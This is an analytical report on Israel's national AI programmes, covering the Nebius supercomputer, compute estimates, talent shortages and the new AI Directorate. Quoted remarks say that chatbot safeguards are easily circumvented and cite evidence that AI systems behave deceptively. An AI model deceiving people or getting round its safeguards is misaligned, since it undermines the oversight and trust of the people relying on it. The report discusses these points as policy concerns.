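The Israel Democracy Institute and Tel Aviv University's Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation reviewed the 2026 edition of the safety report independently of the Israeli government's nominee. In *The 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), a notice published the day after the edition came out, the Shamgar Center thanked Amit Ashkenazi for his contribution on its behalf. He had stressed the need to strengthen traditional regulators as well as specialised AI ones. This only partly matches Katzir's position, since it leaves room for a dedicated AI regulator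 beside the sectoral ones. The Center also urged Israeli readers, among others, to engage with the findings, as panel members are supposed to do.

The newest link is through the United Nations. The General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. One member is Lior Rokach, a professor at Ben-Gurion University, where Katzir wrote his doctorate. Israel's foreign ministry told Rokach about the call for candidates and encouraged him to apply, but he serves in a personal capacity. "I'm not representative of the Israeli state", he told JNS in *Important for Israeli to be on United Nations panel on artificial intelligence*. Katzir got his seat through a government nomination.

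Rokach also chose a different emphasis, saying he would concentrate on AI safety, meaning how to ensure that a system operates as designed and how to build controls against unintended harm. He added that people can easily get around the safeguards in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Katzir's picture of a neutral tool in good or bad hands covers such misuse, but it leaves out Rokach's first concern, a tool that does something nobody wanted.

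The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 went further than either man. The Times of Israel quoted Bengio, who also co-chairs that panel, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. He cited growing evidence that AI systems behave deceptively. Because Bengio leads both projects, agreement between their reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

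In its April 2025 programme document, the Israel Innovation Authority also listed "the AI Safety Institutes" among the international forums in which it said Israel is an active and influential participant. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Several formed an international network in November 2024, and its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Israel was not a founding member. It may have attended as a guest or joined some of the work later, but the document gives no details. The Authority may also have had the safety report in mind, since Britain's institute provides much of the secretariat that handles the panel's comments.

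Israel does not appear to have an AI safety institute. The programme's list of tasks, each assigned to a ministry or agency, includes neither such an institute nor the testing of frontier models. The closest equivalent is the innovation ministry's knowledge centre, which advises on regulation and policy.

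## Computing power, AI experts and the new directorate, 2024–2026

The second phase of the 2021 programme started late. The State Comptroller of Israel (2024) found that the government approved it in February 2023 but the partners did not sign the agreement to carry it out until September 2024. That month the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced that the phase's NIS 500 million would fund work until 2027. New areas included AI training in the army and wider access to government data.

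Katzir called the phase "a critical stage" in keeping Israel a leading power in AI. He argued that government, industry and universities would achieve more by combining their resources, and that Israel's skilled workforce and entrepreneurs would turn the investment into economic value. These arguments support joint spending on AI in general, but not on any particular thing. The Israel Innovation Authority was more specific in its April 2025 programme document, which named shortages of experts, computing power and data, the same three the Berry committee had named in 2020.

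### Public money for a private machine

Companies train large AI models on accelerators, processors such as Nvidia's B200 that run together in large numbers for weeks. In *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026), the Israel Innovation Authority said it wanted more of them in Israel because world demand had made them expensive and slow to get, and because Israelis should be able to train models "without reliance on foreign infrastructure".

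The first reason doesn't require a machine in Israel, since a subsidy could pay for computing time anywhere. The second does, but a local machine removes only part of the dependence, because the chips still come from an American company and the American government can restrict their export. The Israel Innovation Authority acknowledged this in its draft strategy for the industry, *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026). In the Hebrew original, it wrote that access to advanced AI resources increasingly depends on alliances between states, and proposed lobbying the American government for preferential treatment.

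The search for an operator began with a preliminary tender for Google and Amazon, which already held the government's cloud contract. CTech's *Nebius to build Israel’s AI supercomputer* reports that both withdrew but gives no reason. A second call drew four bids, and in May 2025 the Authority chose Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands. Its founder, Arkady Volozh, had earlier founded the Russian search company Yandex. Dror Bin, the Authority's chief executive, said a thorough review had checked for remaining ties to Yandex and that there were none.

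The Israel Innovation Authority's *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer* (2025) put the investment at more than NIS 500 million, of which the state would pay 160 million. Nebius builds and runs the machine. In return for the grant, it sells a fixed amount of computing at a discount to users the Authority selects. Nebius promised twice as much discounted computing as the tender required.

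Nebius offered 4,000 B200s, according to Globes' *Nebius to build Israel's national supercomputer*, and the Authority is allocating 1,000. The state pays about a third of the cost and directs the use of a quarter of the chips, while Nebius can presumably rent out the rest at market prices. If the whole grant goes towards the discounted chips, the state is paying NIS 160,000 (about $45,000) for each. Whether that is a good deal depends on the size and duration of the discount, which the Authority did not give in its announcements. The state does avoid owning hardware that dates quickly.

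The Authority distributes the discounted time through vouchers, which it had never used before. According to November 2025 minutes of the Israel Innovation Authority's council, committees would meet about once a month to examine applications, with different criteria for basic research, applied research and product development. Bin expected high demand, but said the Authority could approve everyone who applied if demand fell below supply.

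### How much computing the machine provides

Applications opened on 18 January 2026 for 1,000 accelerators, 700 of them for companies and 300 for academic research. A company must request at least 16 and a research group at least 8, for one to six months. The accelerators can therefore serve at most 43 company projects and 37 academic projects at a time. If every company project used the minimum, 86 six-month projects or 516 one-month projects could run each year.

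The Authority advertised the full machine at about 16,000 petaflops without stating the numerical precision. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, so the total works out to 4 petaflops for each of the 4,000 chips. Nvidia rates a B200 at roughly 2.25 petaflops for 16-bit numbers and 4.5 for 8-bit numbers, excluding a shortcut that doubles both figures when many of the numbers are zero. The advertised total therefore probably refers to 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, long the usual choice for training, the machine would reach about 9,000 petaflops.

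For a sense of what this can train, suppose one firm received the entire company share for six months (1.57 × 10⁷ seconds) and kept the chips working at 40% of their 16-bit rating:

$$700 \times 2.25\times10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 1.57\times10^{7} \approx 10^{25}\ \text{operations}.$$

That is about the level at which the EU's AI law, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A minimum grant of 16 chips for the same period provides about 2.3 × 10²³ operations, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. It is enough to adapt an existing model or train a specialised one, but far too little to compete with the leading laboratories. The AI company xAI had about 200,000 accelerators in its Colossus cluster in 2025, fifty times as many as the whole Nebius machine, though most were of an older type.

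The Authority does not appear to have published how many projects have received computing time or what they have produced. In August 2026, Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* called the machine inadequate for industry and universities, but gave no waiting times or rejection rates to support this.

### Experts

In CTech's interview *Why AI’s greatest challenge isn’t chips, but people*, published on 7 September 2025, Katzir argued that AI experts take a long time to train. He said a company that wants to build original AI technology needs people with a master's degree or preferably a doctorate, which takes 10–12 years, followed by about three years of work. "You can't fold time", he said. The comparison with chips comes from the headline, but the history of the supercomputer supports his argument, since Nebius had its machine running eight months after winning the contract.

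His figures came from a report by the Authority and the Samuel Neaman Institute, an Israeli policy research centre. They show a shortage, but not a general rise in demand:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open AI positions | 3,400 | 2,434 |
| Positions requiring at least three years' experience | 44% (about 1,500) | 65% (about 1,580) |
| Entry-level positions | 53% (about 1,800) | 31% (about 750) |

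Openings for experienced workers grew by only about 6%, but their share of all openings rose sharply, mainly because more than half of the entry-level openings disappeared. The report nevertheless forecast that total demand would reach 3,628 positions within two years.

Fewer than 1,000 people a year complete advanced research degrees in the relevant subjects in Israel, and only 300–400 of them go into AI. Katzir said that current demand equalled two to three years of graduates and would soon equal four or five. Filling all 2,434 openings would take six to eight years of graduates, so he may have been counting only data scientists, who made up 40% of demand. The backlog would then be 2.4 to 3.2 years now and 3.6 to 4.8 years at the higher level of demand. Firms can't clear it by hiring from one another, because each hire leaves a vacancy elsewhere.

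A bigger difficulty is that firms now ask for experience, which new graduates don't have. Katzir came close to this point in a conference talk that CTech's *There is a severe shortage of AI experts in Israel* covered the same day. He said AI would soon be able to replace junior workers, "who serve as the nucleus for new innovation". If firms stop hiring juniors, more university places will not produce more people with three years' experience. In the talk he proposed better bachelor's degrees, changes to mathematics teaching, bringing experts back to Israel and using the army, none of which gives firms a reason to hire beginners.

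Recruiting abroad avoids the problem because the recruits already have experience. In December 2024 the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) gave NIS 7 million to three groups of organisations to find foreign experts, returning Israelis and people entitled to immigrate under the Law of Return. The groups match candidates to vacancies, mainly at startups, and help them move. The target was at least 200 people in three years, which would add about a fifth to the yearly supply from Israeli universities. The grant is NIS 35,000 per person, which can pay for a search and some help with relocation but can't match a foreign salary. Employer demand is also limited, as only 41% of companies told the Authority's researchers they were open to hiring from abroad, and 27% reported obstacles such as security clearance and time zones.

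The other two schemes start with people already in Israel. One retrains physicists, chemists and mathematicians, because Katzir sees an AI researcher as "first and foremost a scientist, not just a developer". This is probably the quickest way to increase the number of AI researchers in the country, since the recruits have already spent years learning to do research. The other combines military service with research for a master's degree. The training takes just as long, but soldiers can use their years of service for it. The Authority hoped the army would train hundreds of specialists.

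By January 2026 the Authority had launched the retraining and recruitment programmes. It does not appear to have published how many people have completed the retraining or arrived through the recruitment programme. The only known result from a similar effort comes from the new National AI Directorate, which wants to bring 100 scientists back to Israel; by August 2026 just three had agreed to return, Globes reported.

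### Data

The programme's third shortage was access to data. Israel has large collections in fields such as health and agriculture, but they are split among different bodies. The Authority planned to pay for repositories that would combine the data, give researchers and companies access, and deal with privacy, intellectual property and security. In May 2025 it named agriculture, climate and education as examples. By January 2026 it had chosen winners, mainly in health and agricultural technology. Data is a more promising field for a small country than raw computing power, because a richer competitor can't simply buy the same medical records, although those records also make privacy a greater concern.

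### The National AI Directorate

In 2025 Telem, the forum behind the 2021 programme, fell out with the prime minister and Finance Ministry officials, according to Globes. The prime minister and the officials decided to create a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, and Netanyahu asked a committee under Jacob Nagel, a retired brigadier general, for a plan. CTech's *Nagel Committee submits AI report to Netanyahu* reported that the committee recommended spending NIS 25 billion over five years, twenty-five times the budget of the 2021 programme, and that critics complained of the lack of a cost-benefit analysis. The government started the directorate with far less, NIS 120 million for 2025–2026, with a multi-year plan to follow within 120 days, according to Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government*.

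On 12 October 2025, Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal to head the directorate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI*. Askal, a reserve brigadier general, had commanded the army's satellite and mapping intelligence unit and won the Israel Defense Prize. Unlike Katzir, he had no scientific degree and had never worked in high-tech, Globes reported.

The government approved the 2026 programme on 16 June 2026. According to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026), it includes computing infrastructure, a national quantum computer, international alliances, training, a long-term labour market policy, and an institute to connect government with universities, industry and investors. Netanyahu launched the programme at a ceremony on 9 August and promised to make Israel a "global superpower" in AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's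 *Israel launches national AI program, Benjamin Netanyahu vows to become global superpower*.

The plans for accelerators vary enormously in size. One of them comes from a work plan of May 2026, which JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators* covered:

| Plan | Accelerators | Status or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 programme | 1,000 at a discount, on a machine of 4,000 | Open since January 2026 |
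| Nagel Committee, 2025 | 60,000 within two years | Not carried out |
| Work plan, May 2026 | 5,000 a year, 2027–2032 | For universities and the public sector |
| Government resolution, June 2026 | 100,000 | National goal |
| Likely state purchase, August 2026, according to Globes | 3,000–6,000 | Private firms would buy tens of thousands more |

Globes calculated that 100,000 of Nvidia's newest accelerators, at $135,000 each, would cost $13.5 billion. The directorate's whole budget for 2026 was NIS 3 billion, with no published breakdown, and the Finance Ministry had rejected an increase to NIS 3.6 billion. The chips would also need electricity, and the regulator had put a four-month hold on approving grid connections for new data centres while it reconsidered its rules. The directorate was still confident that Israel could supply two gigawatts.

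At that stage the government planned to put the new supercomputer abroad, because building there would be faster. That would defeat the Authority's second reason for the Nebius machine, independence from foreign infrastructure. It is also hard to reconcile with Askal's argument in November 2026 that Israel must develop its own AI and the data centres to run it, or lose its independence, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*.

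The directorate was also supposed to get all the government bodies to move together, which Katzir had described in 2024 as his main difficulty. Globes found that in quantum computing it had instead duplicated the Innovation Authority's work. The government had put the Authority in charge of the field, and the Authority had issued a call for a quantum computer with a budget of NIS 100 million for 2026. The directorate then published its own tender, which had no budget. An unnamed source in the field said the duplication was embarrassing potential foreign partners. Finance Ministry officials had similar doubts about making both Telem and the directorate responsible for buying chips.

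Much of this criticism comes from anonymous sources, some of them in rival parts of the government. The directorate has advantages that Telem lacked, including direct access to the prime minister and three times as much money in one year as Telem's programme had in six. Telem's record was mixed. The Authority credits Telem with raising Israel from 47th place in 2023 to 14th in 2025 for government strategy in an international AI index compiled by the British news company Tortoise. But Israel's overall place in the index fell from fifth in 2021 to ninth in 2024, before recovering to seventh.

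### What became of Katzir's post

On 18 August 2026 Globes reported that Katzir had resigned, as had Yoav Shoham, the Stanford professor who chaired the programme's scientific committee. It gave no dates or reasons. Katzir was still in office on 7 September 2025, the date CTech gives for both the interview and the report of his talk, so he left within the following eleven months. Globes mentioned the resignations just after the dispute over Telem, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

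Katzir's responsibilities seem to have been divided between the directorate and Assaf Horowitz, whom the Israel Innovation Authority (2026) appointed vice president for AI on 19 August 2026. The directorate took over coordination across the government, as the Authority acknowledged in its draft strategy. Horowitz leads the Authority's AI activities and carries out the national strategy in its work with high-tech companies. The Authority did not describe him as Katzir's successor, and his job is narrower than Katzir's, which included helping to align ministries. Horowitz has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and spent eight years running Brainvivo, a company that builds AI based on models of brain activity. Bin, who welcomed the appointment, had announced in May that he would step down, according to CTech.

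As far as is known, the 2021 programme has not formally ended. Its computing vouchers remain available, and the Authority has given both 2026 and 2027 as the programme's final year. New national initiatives now come from the directorate. In November 2026 it launched an "AI impact institute" to work on nine national challenges, including health, education and the ageing population, and to complete five missions within a year, according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026). The research institute planned under the 2021 programme was instead meant to do both basic and applied science.

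### AI safety in the 2026 programme

The 2026 programme addresses misuse of AI more than failures of the technology. Its clearest safety measure is a campaign against deepfakes. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) linked the campaign to hundreds of fabrications that Iran had spread on social media over the previous year. The Jerusalem Post reported that the directorate wanted rules that would bring order to the field without stifling innovation. The Innovation Authority's separate draft strategy goes a little further and proposes special safety certification for autonomous systems.

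Like its predecessor, the 2026 programme does not appear to include a safety institute or tests of advanced models. It also does not appear to include research on keeping AI systems under human control. When Askal warns about control, he means control by foreign companies and states. The directorate has asked for proposals for an Israeli language model, partly in case a foreign supplier cuts Israel off. An Israeli model would remove that danger, but developers in Israel would have to find out for themselves whether it was safe.

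The planned computing power makes this more pressing. The 2021 programme could reasonably leave the risks of frontier models to other countries, since the companies' entire share of its computing power would take six months to reach the EU's threshold. By the same calculation, 100,000 chips only as fast as the B200 would reach about 140 times that threshold in six months if one developer could use them all.
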